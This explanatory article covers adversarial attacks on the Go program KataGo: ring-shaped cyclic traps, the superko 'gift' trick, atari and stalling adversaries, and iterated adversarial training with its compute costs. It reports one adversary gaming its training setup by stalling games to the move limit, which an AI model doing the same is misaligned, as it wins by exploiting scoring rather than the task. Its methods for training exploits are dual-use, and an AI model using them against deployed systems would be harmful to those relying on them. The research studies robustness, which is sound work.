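The two sides agree about almost all the facts, but one asks how KataGo does against people who are trying to play good Go, and the other asks whether any person can beat it. A reply to the reader who had wondered about the 100,000 visits came close to combining the two views, calling KataGo strongly superhuman "unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness". That exception hardly matters to someone who wants an opponent or a teacher, so "superhuman" is a fair description for their purposes, but it matters more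 than the rating to someone who has to rely on a program that others have a reason to make fail.

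## Why the networks misjudge ring-shaped groups

A person can see that a ring-shaped group is in danger by counting its liberties. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that KataGo's network also counts them, but by a method that goes wrong when a group closes into a loop. His hypothesis fits much of the evidence, but nobody has found such a calculation inside the network, and experiments with a different type of network have since complicated his explanation.

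### Passing counts from stone to stone

Until 2026 KataGo's main networks were convolutional, which means they processed the board in layers, each combining information only from small neighbourhoods. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked stores 256 numbers for every point at each layer. Each of these numbers, taken across the whole board, forms a 19×19 grid called a channel. A layer calculates a point's numbers from the previous layer's numbers at that point and the eight points around it. Information passed this way moves one point per layer, so it needs at least 18 layers to get from one corner to the opposite one. Wu compares this to the game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next.

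A programmer counting a group's liberties would keep a list of the points already counted. Wu suggests that the networks learned a method that takes less computation, in which some channels carry partial counts along the group in each direction. If the count from a stone's eastern neighbour is three and the stone has one liberty of its own, the count passed west is four. This works for a tree-shaped group because every branch ends and each liberty enters a given count once. In a ring, the count can return to where it started and add the same liberties again.

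The following example illustrates the idea and does not describe a circuit that anyone has observed in KataGo. Twelve stones form a closed ring, numbered clockwise. Stones 3, 6, 9 and 12 each touch one liberty, all at different points, so the ring has four liberties. At every step, each stone adds its own liberties to the count that the stone before it held one step earlier:

c_i(t) = l_i + c_{i−1}(t − 1)

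Here c_i(t) is the count at stone i after t steps, all counts start at zero, and l_i is the number of liberties that stone i touches. Stone 1 receives its count from stone 12. Replacing stone 1 with an enemy stone breaks the ring, so stone 2 no longer receives a count. The table shows the count at stone 12.

| Steps | Closed ring | Broken ring |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 24 | 8 | 4 |
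| 36 | 12 | 4 |

The network under attack had 40 blocks, each with two convolutions in the standard design, so a message could go around even a 30-stone ring more than twice. The hypothesis predicts only that the count will be too high, not that it will exactly double, because training sets the weights in each layer separately.

An inflated liberty count would produce the kind of neglect that the attack exploits. Suppose the ring has four liberties and the group inside it has six, none of them shared. The ring loses the race even if its owner moves first, but if its liberties are counted twice, it seems to win comfortably with eight. Each liberty the attacker fills then lowers the doubled count by two. After one such move, the race still looks won, at six against six with the ring's owner to play. After the next, it looks lost, but by then the ring has only two real liberties. This resembles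 the late collapse in KataGo's estimates during real games.

A miscount of liberties alone does not easily explain why KataGo's estimate of its winning chances often stays above 99% until one move before the capture. The ring must be nearly out of liberties by then, and KataGo's input already marks stones whose group has one, two or three liberties, so the network does not need to compute such small totals.

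Wu, posting as lightvector, gave a broader version of the idea in *Ars Technica article about go*. He suggested that the network in effect follows the group in every direction, counting eyes as well as liberties, and treats the group as alive if it finds two eyes. It would then count a ring's single eye twice. A group with two real eyes is safe even with only two liberties, so this double counting could keep the estimate high after the input has marked the ring as short of liberties. Wu called this description an oversimplification, but it explains the end of these games better than a liberty count does.

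### Why training did not correct the method

Wu contrasts two rules that a network could learn. One counts the distinct empty points next to the group. The other adds up liberties from stone to stone without tracking which ones it has already counted. The first is mathematically neater, but the second needs less memory and is simpler to carry out. Programmers make the same mistake when they write a graph search that works on trees but fails on loops because they forgot to mark the nodes it has visited.

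In ordinary Go the two rules nearly always agree. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are extremely common, and a network needs only a few layers to recognise them. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for another reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years and is usually reported in the Go news. Even then the wrong rule often gives the right answer, because many rings have enough eyes or liberties to live.

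KataGo had played more than 50 million training games before the attack, so even at a rate of 0.1%, tens of thousands of them could have contained a ring. But learning to judge rings correctly would have improved the training results very little. If misjudging a ring added 4 to the prediction error in one game out of 2,000, fixing it would lower the average error by only 0.002, and the network could probably reduce the error more by using the same channels for something else.

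After KataGo's developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of its training games from ring positions, the network's judgements of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. Wu took this as a sign that rings had made up a much smaller share of earlier training. The change also shows that a convolutional network can learn to judge many of these positions correctly, so the architecture alone does not make the error inevitable.

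### What editing the board reveals

The best evidence that the ring matters comes from Wu's edits to the board. In one illustration he compared three kinds of position in which one player's stones surround an enemy group. KataGo misjudges the first, in which the surrounding stones link up into a closed ring. It correctly judges the other two, in which the inner group is still trapped but the surrounding stones don't link back to themselves. The result was the same whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the group inside. Wu was answering a reader who doubted the hypothesis because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems with liberties inside a group.

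KataGo also predicts the final owner of every point, so Wu could see which group the network had misjudged. He changed one feature at a time, such as a connection, an eye or a liberty, and checked how these predictions changed. The large error appeared when an added connection closed the ring.

In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a 2023 forum thread, RobertJasiek questioned whether such tests reveal what a network has learned. He asked how anyone could know, without examining the network's internals, that it had a concept of living groups at all, let alone a wrong one. Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!" He said his view rested partly on direct inspection and partly on guesses from outside, and elsewhere he put his confidence in the general explanation at over 70%.

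In the same thread, Wu described an older experiment that supports the telephone analogy. He had trained small networks with too few layers to carry information across the whole board. When a long group had two eyes at one end, these networks predicted that the stones near the eyes would live, but their predictions became uncertain for stones farther along the same group, because information about the eyes had not reached that far. KataGo's *Extra Networks* download page similarly warns that a network with only six blocks may be unusually weak when very large groups or capturing races are involved.

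KataGo supplements the telephone method with a mechanism that collects information from the whole board within a single layer. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes this as one of his first improvements on AlphaZero. It helps with board-wide matters, such as who is ahead or whether there are ko threats in another corner. But a summary of the whole board does not identify which stones are connected to each other, so it would not by itself prevent a double count.

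The edits show that a closed ring triggers the error, but a different faulty rule could also be sensitive to rings. In the interview, Wu says that people are "not entirely sure" of the cause, and he discusses a rule of thumb for false eyes. A false eye is an enclosed point that looks like an eye but cannot keep its group alive, because the opponent can cut off some of the stones around it. Roughly, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule can fail on a ring, because stones that look separable at the eye are connected through the rest of the ring. One such group, the two-headed dragon, lives with two eyes that both look false.

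A network that relied on the false-eye rule would evaluate some living rings as dead. KataGo makes the opposite mistake in the cyclic attack, where it evaluates a doomed ring as safe. The rule may explain other errors with rings, or an error about the group inside, but double counting better explains the overconfidence that the attack exploits.

### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the error in the network's activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer. They compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed ring and one without. To make a pair, they swapped the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or moved one stone by one point. These changes did not affect the best move or the fate of any group.

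The first pair was an artificial position, the second came from a game a team member had played against KataGo, and the third was adapted from one of the adversary's games. The ring was doomed in the first two pairs and alive in the third. The team also made a control pair in which the ring was already broken and the altered stone made no difference.

At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board between the ring and its broken version. The two clearest, which the team labelled M4 and K15, differed clearly in all three pairs but not in the control. The difference was fainter when the ring was alive. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern.

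Wang and colleagues gave one ring position to two versions of KataGo, one from before training on such positions and one from after, and the same channels differed between them. They then compared nine versions from different stages of training. The two that had trained on rings differed from the attacked network much more than the ordinary versions did. This difference was small up to about layer 11 and became pronounced around layers 21 and 22.

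These results show that the network processes a closed ring differently, but they don't show that a liberty count travels around it. The unusual channels were active across the whole board, not just along the ring, and their signs reversed depending on whose turn it was. A channel carrying information about who is winning would also behave this way. It would have to change between the two versions of the doomed rings, because the network's evaluation changed greatly between them. Wang and colleagues say the channels may not be the root cause, since differences between the networks begin several layers earlier.

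A more decisive test would be to copy the values of these channels from the broken ring into the calculation for the closed one. If the evaluation then became correct, that would show that the channels at least carry the error. Researchers would have to repeat the test on earlier layers to find its source.

Later work on Go networks has not settled the matter. In the online discussion of Wu's hypothesis, the researcher Haoxing Du said she had studied Leela Zero's policy network, but not this attack. A group in a related research programme had looked into a problem connected with counting liberties but made little progress. Du thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works.

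*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) measures how much combinations of stones contribute to a value network's output. A professional player helped to interpret the results. Some matched ordinary Go knowledge, such as a stone losing value because its neighbours already serve the same purpose, but others were baffling. In one game, the network counted a combination of three stones in White's favour and another, which shared two of those stones, in Black's. The method can reveal surprising local judgements, but a ring may involve dozens of stones that matter because of how they all connect.

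### Why search does not average the error away

The errors in a search are neither fully shared nor fully independent, so how much averaging helps depends on how closely they are correlated. Suppose the search averages N evaluations, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

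σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The second part shrinks as N grows, but the first does not, so the variance never falls below ρσ². The table gives the typical size of the remaining error, which is the square root of the variance.

| Correlation ρ | 100 positions | 10,000 positions | 10 million positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10σ | 0.01σ | 0.0003σ |
| 0.01 | 0.14σ | 0.10σ | 0.10σ |
| 0.5 | 0.71σ | 0.71σ | 0.71σ |
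| 0.9 | 0.95σ | 0.95σ | 0.95σ |

With a correlation of even 1%, visits beyond 10,000 barely reduce the error. In a cyclic game the correlation is probably much higher, because nearly every position in the search contains the same ring. The search may try hundreds of moves elsewhere on the board, but the network misjudges the ring each time.

The formula treats the search as a plain average of the network's guesses about positions. A real search can also find the capture, and the evaluations after it are right. Wang and colleagues tested how much search this takes. Their Go expert chose ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move to an earlier version of the cyclic adversary. In each game, the expert found the last position where KataGo could still have won. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits.

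| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

More search clearly helped in these positions. The test also avoids a problem with win rates, which could improve just because a program that searches more builds fewer rings.

But the final adversary had trained against victims with up to 131,072 visits, and its traps took more moves to play out. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in 25 games from the earlier adversary against KataGo at lower search. Wang and colleagues then took five games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits at its last chance to win. It still chose a losing move in all five.

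Even a search with a billion visits can miss a capture eight moves away, because so few visits follow the whole line. If each of the attacker's four moves gets 1% of the visits at that position, at most about ten of the billion visits reach the capture, too few to affect the average evaluation.

### A network that can see the whole board

If the error comes from passing information between neighbouring points, a different type of network, the transformer, might avoid it. In a transformer, each point can draw on information from every other point within a single layer, however far apart they are. It does this through attention, an operation that calculates how much weight each point should give to the others.

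Chess programmers had already seen the benefit. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the chess program's convolutional networks had struggled with ideas involving distant squares, because information about a piece in one corner needed at least seven steps to reach the opposite corner. Without search, Lc0's best transformer was nearly 300 Elo points stronger than its best convolutional network, with fewer parameters and less computation.

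In early 2023 Wu had no idea whether a transformer would do better on rings and knew of nobody who had tried one in Go. Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained one to find out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They kept KataGo's general method of self-play and tree search but replaced the convolutional core with a vision transformer, a design first developed for images.

The new program was strong enough for a meaningful test. FAR AI's page *Vision transformer* estimates its rating at 3,877 with 32,768 visits per move, about level with the strongest professionals. It beat the seven-dan professional Yilun Yang at 65,536 visits. It lost to the four-dan Ryan Li after misplaying the flying dagger opening, then won a rematch in which Li agreed to avoid that opening. The team had not trained it on the flying dagger examples that KataGo's developers added to KataGo's training.

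The original cyclic adversary, without retraining, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. This is close to its results against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, both convolutional programs. In all three matchups the adversary was planning around KataGo's replies, so the low figure does not show that the transformer resists the attack.

After Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo by hand, also beat the transformer at that setting. He gave the stones outside the ring plenty of liberties, so the program would have had to detect the danger early to save itself.

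In one sampled game, the adversary built its inner group between moves 17 and 49, and the transformer completed its ring around that group only at move 248. The transformer captured the inner group at move 255, which removed the immediate threat to its ring. The adversary then built another group in the emptied space and captured the ring at move 335.

Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution is not the root cause and named self-play as a likely remaining candidate. Their experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without a convolutional core, but convolution may still contribute to it, and the two kinds of network may fail for different reasons.

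The experiment weakens one of the two ideas in Wu's hypothesis but leaves the other plausible. A transformer does not need to pass a liberty count from neighbour to neighbour, so the telephone analogy cannot be the whole explanation. But it still has to work out which stones belong to the same group, which in Go depends on a chain of connections. Because it also lacks examples of rings, it could easily learn a shortcut that works on ordinary groups and fails on rings. Repeating Wu's edits on this network, by cutting the ring while keeping the inner group trapped, would show whether the closed loop also misleads it.

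### ResTNet's results on rings

ResTNet, a hybrid network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks, has produced more encouraging figures. The convolutional blocks pick up local shapes, and the transformer blocks connect distant parts of the board. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, published at the IJCAI conference in 2025.

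They compared a ten-block hybrid network, with three transformer blocks, to a ten-block fully convolutional network. To save computation, they trained both on a million games between strong human players instead of by self-play. They then tested both on 24 of Wang and colleagues' games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo.

| Test | Convolutional network | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in judging the rings' fate | 2.58 | 1.07 |
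| Share of games lost to the cyclic adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Accuracy in predicting ladders | 59.15% | 80.01% |
| Win rate against four KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

Each network played 720 games against the adversary, 30 from each of 24 starting positions that already contained a ring. The difference between the two loss rates is far too large to be due to chance in that many games.

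The error on rings is still high. The network predicts the owner of each point on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black, and the correct answer is one of the two ends. A network that answered 0 for every stone, meaning complete uncertainty, would have a mean squared error of exactly 1. If the reported error is an average over the stones of the rings, as its size suggests, the convolutional network was mostly confident in the wrong answer, while ResTNet did about as well overall as a network that always answered 0. That is an improvement, because uncertainty might at least lead a program to defend, but ResTNet still doesn't judge rings reliably.

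Ju and colleagues also did not retrain the adversary against ResTNet. The vision transformer looked much safer before Tseng and colleagues retrained their adversary against it, so a determined attacker may be able to beat ResTNet in far more than 23.91% of games. The test games started with a ring already on the board, so they do not measure how often an attacker could create one from an empty board.

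Transformer blocks helped only in some arrangements. Ju and colleagues trained six-block networks by self-play on the 9×9 board and tested them against a set of KataGo networks. A pure transformer won 39.85% of its games, a pure convolutional network won 54.6%, and the best hybrid won 60.8%. These networks were small and trained briefly, so the comparison does not rule out strong pure transformers, but it suggests that local processing is useful in Go when training is limited.

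Maps of ResTNet's attention give some idea of what the transformer blocks do. In one example, attention from a single point concentrated on white stones across the board, all of which survived to the end of the game. In a ladder position, it concentrated on the stones threatened with capture and the distant stone they could connect to. These selected examples do not show how the network evaluates whether a ring can live, but they suggest that it combines information from distant parts of the board in a way that matters for both rings and ladders.

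### KataGo's transformer networks

KataGo adopted transformers in 2026. According to its training site, version 1.17.0, released on 29 July, was the first official version to support them. The developers added the first transformer to the main training run on 25 August and began switching self-play to the new networks. By autumn a transformer was the highest-rated network in the run. The developers noted on 15 September that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

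The game-analysis service AI Sensei adopted the new design soon after its release and promised fewer misreads in complicated fights, but it did not publish a test of ring positions. The ratings on KataGo's site do not measure the blind spot either, because they come from games between KataGo networks, where such traps seldom arise.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on these transformers. They may well evaluate rings better than the networks of 2022 did, but that would not show that the architecture is the reason, because KataGo's training has included ring positions since December 2022. An adversary from 2022 or 2023 would also be a weak test. A better test would be to train a new adversary against a KataGo transformer and another, with the same amount of computation, against a convolutional network trained on the same games.

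### Weighing the explanations

Self-play may cause the misjudgment for a reason besides the rarity of rings. Two copies of a program that both rate a ring as safe will rarely attack it, so the recorded results reinforce the mistake. More varied opponents would include some that attacked, and the network could learn from those games. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing an opponent with the same strength and reasoning discourages exploration and can leave a program stuck.

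ResTNet's comparison network is some evidence against this view. It was fully convolutional and had learned from human games without self-play, yet it badly misjudged the rings and lost 70% of its games from those positions. The network was small and may have had trouble with any very large group, so this is not a clean test. Still, it suggests that a network can acquire the weakness from any collection of games, human or self-play, in which dangerous rings are rare.

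Architecture probably affects how severe the weakness is. ResTNet's lower error is direct evidence that transformer blocks can help, at least in small networks facing an adversary that has not adapted to them. But the vision transformer's losses show that attention alone does not remove the problem. One participant in the discussion with Wu pointed out that architecture and self-play could also jointly contribute to the weakness. A network that cannot recognise rings in general might learn to avoid them in one corner, start losing to them in another, and forget what it learned about the first corner as it trains on the second.

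The broadest explanation is that deep learning tends to find rules that fit the common cases, and training does little to push it towards more general ones. Wu leans towards this view in the interview. He says a person can usually grasp the idea of a ring after a few examples, whereas a network seems to need examples of many separate combinations of liberties, eyes, kos and neighbouring groups, and there are too many to cover them all. This would explain why both architectures fail, and why KataGo has also lost to an attack that does not use rings. But it cannot by itself explain why rings are such a consistent weakness when the networks handle so many other rare positions well.

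Wu's contrast between the two counting rules supplies that missing part, even if his account of convolution is wrong in detail. A simple rule for judging groups and the correct rule give very different answers in only a few cases, including rings, and the difference hardly ever matters in ordinary games. It matters even less often in self-play, and convolution may make the simple rule easier to learn. The evidence favours this combination over any single cause, but the explanation is still inferred from how the networks behave. One inexpensive check would be to train a network whose input gives the exact number of liberties of every group, whereas KataGo's input gives exact counts only up to three. If the network still misjudged rings, a faulty liberty count could not be the main cause.

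## Attempts to train the weakness away since 2022

KataGo's developers responded to the cyclic attack by adding ring positions to the program's training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions that the developers had written by hand to resemble the adversary's. Go players online found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. The developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. They were already training KataGo on other rare positions this way. By late 2023, around 14% of its self-play games started from unusual positions, including the flying dagger variations.

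These games start with the ring already on the board, so a search is much more likely to reach the capture than in an ordinary game. When one side does capture the ring, the result corrects the value network.

The original adversary gradually stopped beating KataGo over several hundred million training steps. According to FAR AI's page *Adversarial policies in Go*, the network released in May 2023 won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against this adversary without any search. The 2022 network had lost every such game. By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary.

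These games tested KataGo only against an adversary that was no longer being trained. When Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the May 2023 network, it won 47% of games against KataGo playing at 4,096 visits per move. The extra training took about 1,155 V100-days, roughly half as much as the original adversary's training.

Tseng and colleagues then attacked two later KataGo networks, which had received more than twice as much training on rings. They also built a stronger defence, in addition to the vision transformer described in the previous section.

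### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways, because a program could take a lot of computation to attack and still make mistakes that no person would make.

Human robustness concerns mistakes that a person would avoid. Its definition uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about a game and can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if, without hindsight, this person could never consistently and intentionally achieve a substantially better result, which in Go means a win instead of a loss.

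The definition includes the observer because a person who had to choose when to step in would have to predict the program's errors. It also requires the person to act intentionally, which excludes habits that help only by luck. Some beginners, for example, waste moves capturing stones that are already dead. This can accidentally prevent a trap from working, but they lose the habit as they improve.

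Training-compute robustness is the cost of building a successful adversary. For a program π with a fixed amount of search,

R_p(π) = the smallest C(A) among adversaries A that beat π in at least a share 1 − p of games

Here C(A) is the computation needed to train A, and A may use no more computation per move than π. Experiments give only an upper limit on R_p, because nobody can try every way of training an adversary. A second copy of π would win half its games against π, so R_0.5 is at most the computation needed to train π. If the attacker can copy π's weights, R_0.5 is zero.

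Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results improve when it searches more. To measure it, Tseng and colleagues compare how each victim does against an adversary with how it does against a copy of itself that always uses 512 visits. All their defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat this copy, so extra search was a poor defence against them.

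None of the programs was human-robust either. In the ring positions that Tseng and colleagues illustrate, an amateur could almost always save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first.

### The gift attack

To look for weaknesses that did not involve rings, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to use rings, and trained it against KataGo's December 2023 network. It found a new method of attack and won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, which is above the researchers' estimated threshold for superhuman play.

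The trick uses a pattern that Go players call "sending two, returning one". In a simplified version, A, B and C are three points in a row. The adversary's stones surround A and B on their other sides, and KataGo's stones surround C on its other sides.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | empty | KataGo | empty |
| KataGo plays at A | KataGo | KataGo | empty |
| The adversary plays at C and captures both stones | empty | empty | adversary |
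| KataGo wants to play at B and capture the stone at C | empty | KataGo | empty |

The last row is identical to the first, so positional superko forbids the capture. KataGo has to play somewhere else, and the adversary can then play at B. This connects the adversary's stone at C to the rest of its group and leaves A as an eye. If the group already has one eye elsewhere, it now has two and lives.

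Even without the superko rule, KataGo would gain nothing from the gift. It could capture at B, but that would return the board to its earlier position with the adversary to move, as if KataGo had passed. KataGo could have avoided this by playing at C instead. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained with superko rules, and its network's input marks the moves those rules forbid.

FAR AI's page *Positional adversarial training* describes one of these games. By move 24, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98%. It makes its first gift at move 206, when the mistake doesn't affect the result, and repeats it several times. At move 263, the adversary forms an eye at the top of the board, so another gift there would bring a large dead group back to life. KataGo makes that gift at move 344 but still seems to be ahead. At move 366, it makes the same mistake on the left side, and the adversary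 wins by 10.5 points.

The weakness had probably been in KataGo's networks for some time. After Tseng and colleagues told Wu about the attack, he examined older networks and found that they misjudged the same positions. The adversary could not reliably exploit the weakness in other networks, and it won less often against older ones of the same design. Wu thought it more likely that the adversary had specialised in leading the December network into the trap than that newer networks had acquired the weakness.

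The adversary also exploited the training setup. Many of its games ran to the limit of 900 moves through long ko fights, and the software then scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues worried that the adversary might stall in positions that looked winning but would be lost if play continued. When they counted games that reached the limit as losses for the adversary, the share of such games fell from 59% to 22%. When they penalized these games more than the heaviest normal defeat, the share fell to zero.

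The gift attack becomes much weaker when KataGo searches more. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo with the original ring attack, also won with the gift attack, but only when KataGo played without search. At 256 and 512 visits he set up the required shapes several times, but KataGo never offered the gift.

### New rings against KataGo

Tseng and colleagues also continued training the May 2023 adversary against a series of new KataGo networks as they came out, and called the result the continuous adversary. It won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and the researchers suspect KataGo's training on rings left fewer openings for an attack.

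In February 2024 Wu added positions from the continuous and gift adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, neither adversary was much of a threat. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary again, this time against the May 2024 network. They called the result the big adversary because it builds larger, more oblong rings.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
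|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | continuous | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | continuous | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | big | 65,536 | 35% |
| May 2024 | gift | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | continuous | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | big | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | big | 65,536 | 56% |

The big adversary needed only 293 V100-days of further training, compared with 1,098 for the continuous adversary, and its win rate was still rising when the team stopped. It also did better than the continuous adversary against the December network at 65,536 visits, although it had not trained on that network and had never faced KataGo with more than 1,024 visits in training. The May network may therefore have been no easier to attack than the December one, and the continuous adversary may have settled on a ring that was hard to improve.

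The defence had an effect. The original adversary had won 72% of games against the 2022 network at 10 million visits, whereas the big adversary won 56% at 65,536 visits.

Against the December network at 512 visits, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win with the continuous adversary's ring. In many failed attempts, he completed the encirclement but KataGo defended in time. He succeeded by disguising the decisive threat with a move that filled a liberty of the ring and also threatened to cut off a valuable group of stones attached to it. KataGo gave up those stones, which still left it comfortably ahead, and then played elsewhere when it should have saved the ring.

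The big adversary's approach was easier to copy. Pelrine used it to beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He had beaten an earlier KataGo at 100,000 visits in 2023, so the training on rings may have made his task harder. However, he did not report trying the new attack against more search.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had to fit the ring positions into a training run meant mainly to make the program strong. Tseng and colleagues devoted a much larger share of training to the defence and had the network play against live opponents. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary.

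In each round, the victim first trained against the latest adversary, which stayed fixed. These games made up 18% of the total, and the rest were self-play games to preserve the victim's general skill. The victim used 300 visits per move and the adversary 600. Once the victim's win rate stopped rising, the victim was held fixed while the adversary trained against it. The next round began with the new adversary.

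The table gives the cost of each side's training and the kind of group that the new adversary built inside the ring.

| Round | Inner group | Victim's training (V100-days) | Adversary's training (V100-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small and alive | 61 | 238 |
| 2 | very large | 16 | 439 |
| 3 | no distinctive shape reported | 10 | 273 |
| 4 to 6 | small, at the edge of the adversary's own area | 58 | 2,361 |
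| 7 and 8 | contains up to three kos | 52 | 799 |
| 9 | a diamond of four stones | 85 | 1,005 |

With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training to beat, though the victims rarely reached 100%. At 4 visits, they remained easy to beat. They continued to beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because their training data still included all the games from those rounds.

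The adversary from the ninth round won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The final victim had not trained against this adversary, so the result measures how well nine rounds of training had prepared it for the next attack.

The paper's introduction gives a win rate of 90% for this adversary and 92% for a retrained cyclic adversary against KataGo, without stating how many visits the victims used. Readers can't compare these figures with the lower ones, because the same adversary may win nearly every game against a victim that searches little and fewer than half against one that searches a lot.

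The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly even against the victims they had trained on. Tseng and colleagues think these adversaries got stuck refining the first strategy that worked a little. If so, those rounds gave the next victims poor practice. The researchers doubt that the victims in those rounds were especially robust, because the ninth adversary beat every victim in the series.

The defence also reduced general playing strength. The undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defended network when both had 4,096 visits. That corresponds to about 115 Elo points, a small loss for a program so far above the best humans.

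### Two adversaries from outside the series

All nine adversaries descended from the original one and had played every victim in turn. A real attacker might encounter only the finished program, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries, which had never played the earlier victims, against the final one.

The atari adversary began from the same early version as the gift adversary. (Atari is the Go term for a group with one liberty left.) Its attack again targets a ring, though an unusual one. The adversary draws the victim into building a long ring held together by bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them. If the opponent plays at one of the two points, playing at the other keeps the pairs connected, so the shape is normally strong. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to split one of the joints. The victim connects, which fills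 a liberty the ring needs, and the adversary captures the whole ring. Throughout, the adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari, and the victim could save itself by capturing some of them.

The other adversary, which the team called the stalling adversary, starts from the original cyclic adversary and passes on its first few moves. When it plays Black, it depends on a KataGo setting that stops White from passing in reply, which would end the game at once and give White the win on komi. With that setting off, this attack fails. FAR AI's page *Iterated adversarial training* suggests that passing might create unfamiliar positions or help the adversary build long groups near the edge, but does not settle on an explanation.

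| Adversary | Win rate, victim at 512 visits | Win rate, victim at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 81% | 4% |
| Stalling | 91% | 5% |

These results make the defence look better than the ninth adversary's did. A victim searching 4,096 positions per move would beat both adversaries nearly every time. The atari adversary's win rate at 256 visits passed 60% after about 500 V100-days, sooner than the original adversary's did against the undefended network. Reaching similar results at 1,024 visits then took slightly more than four times as much computation, partly because training games against a searching victim require more of it. The adversary's progress later stalled.

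It is unclear whether longer training would have overcome this. The original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred V100-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The final victim had lost to the ninth adversary at 65,536 visits, so a successful attack existed that these two adversaries had not found.

Tseng and colleagues could not tell in advance which attacks would still work when the victim searched more. The continuous, big and ninth adversaries all worked well at high visits, and all had started from adversaries that already beat a strong victim that used search. The stalling adversary had started the same way, but its attack failed at high visits. Chance and the order of opponents in training may matter as much as the starting point.

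### The costs of attack and defence

In the nine-round experiment, training the victims took 282 V100-days in total, while training the adversaries took about 5,100, or 18 times as much. Some of the difference came from inefficient experiments. The team thinks it could have saved 420 V100-days in the fourth round alone by starting the adversary against the finished victim with very little search. Even so, learning to stop an existing attack takes much less compute than finding a new one.

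The attacks look less compute-intensive when compared with all the compute used to train the victim. The next table counts each adversary's whole training, including that of the earlier adversaries it was trained from.

| Victim | Adversary | Adversary's total training (V100-days) | Share of victim's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 1,865 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | continuous | 4,476 | 13% |
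| KataGo, May 2024 | big | 3,671 | 9% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | atari | 1,401 | 5% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | ninth | 7,337 | 26% |

The big adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, so the network's R_0.5 at that setting is at most 9% of its training compute. The ninth adversary's results put the final victim's R_0.5 at no more than 26% at 4,096 visits. They set no limit at 65,536 visits, because the adversary won fewer than half its games there.

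These shares overstate how much compute the defenders used for security, because nearly all of KataGo's training went into playing ordinary Go well. KataGo's main run used about 18,400 V100-days between December 2022 and May 2024. If games from ring positions made up 0.3% of this run and took as much compute as other games, the defence used around 55 V100-days. The big adversary's further training alone took more than five times that.

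Anyone can download a KataGo network and attack it for as long as they like while the network stays the same. The developers can respond only after they see the attack, in a later network. Defending takes fewer resources than attacking, which would give the defender the advantage if both sides took turns forever and losses in between didn't matter. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, which is reasonable for a program that people download and leave unchanged.

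### Why protection does not spread

Over the nine rounds, the victims had trained against all nine predecessors of the winning attack, most of which differed from it in ways a person would find unimportant. A player who has learned to count a ring's liberties and capture the inner group in time can handle the rings from all nine rounds, but the victims apparently learned something narrower.

In the interview published by Go Magic in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He attributed the remaining failures to the huge number of combinations of liberties, eyes, kos and neighbouring groups. The number of cases grows further with the size of the ring and with details such as liberties that two groups share or that the attacker can fill only after a preparatory move.

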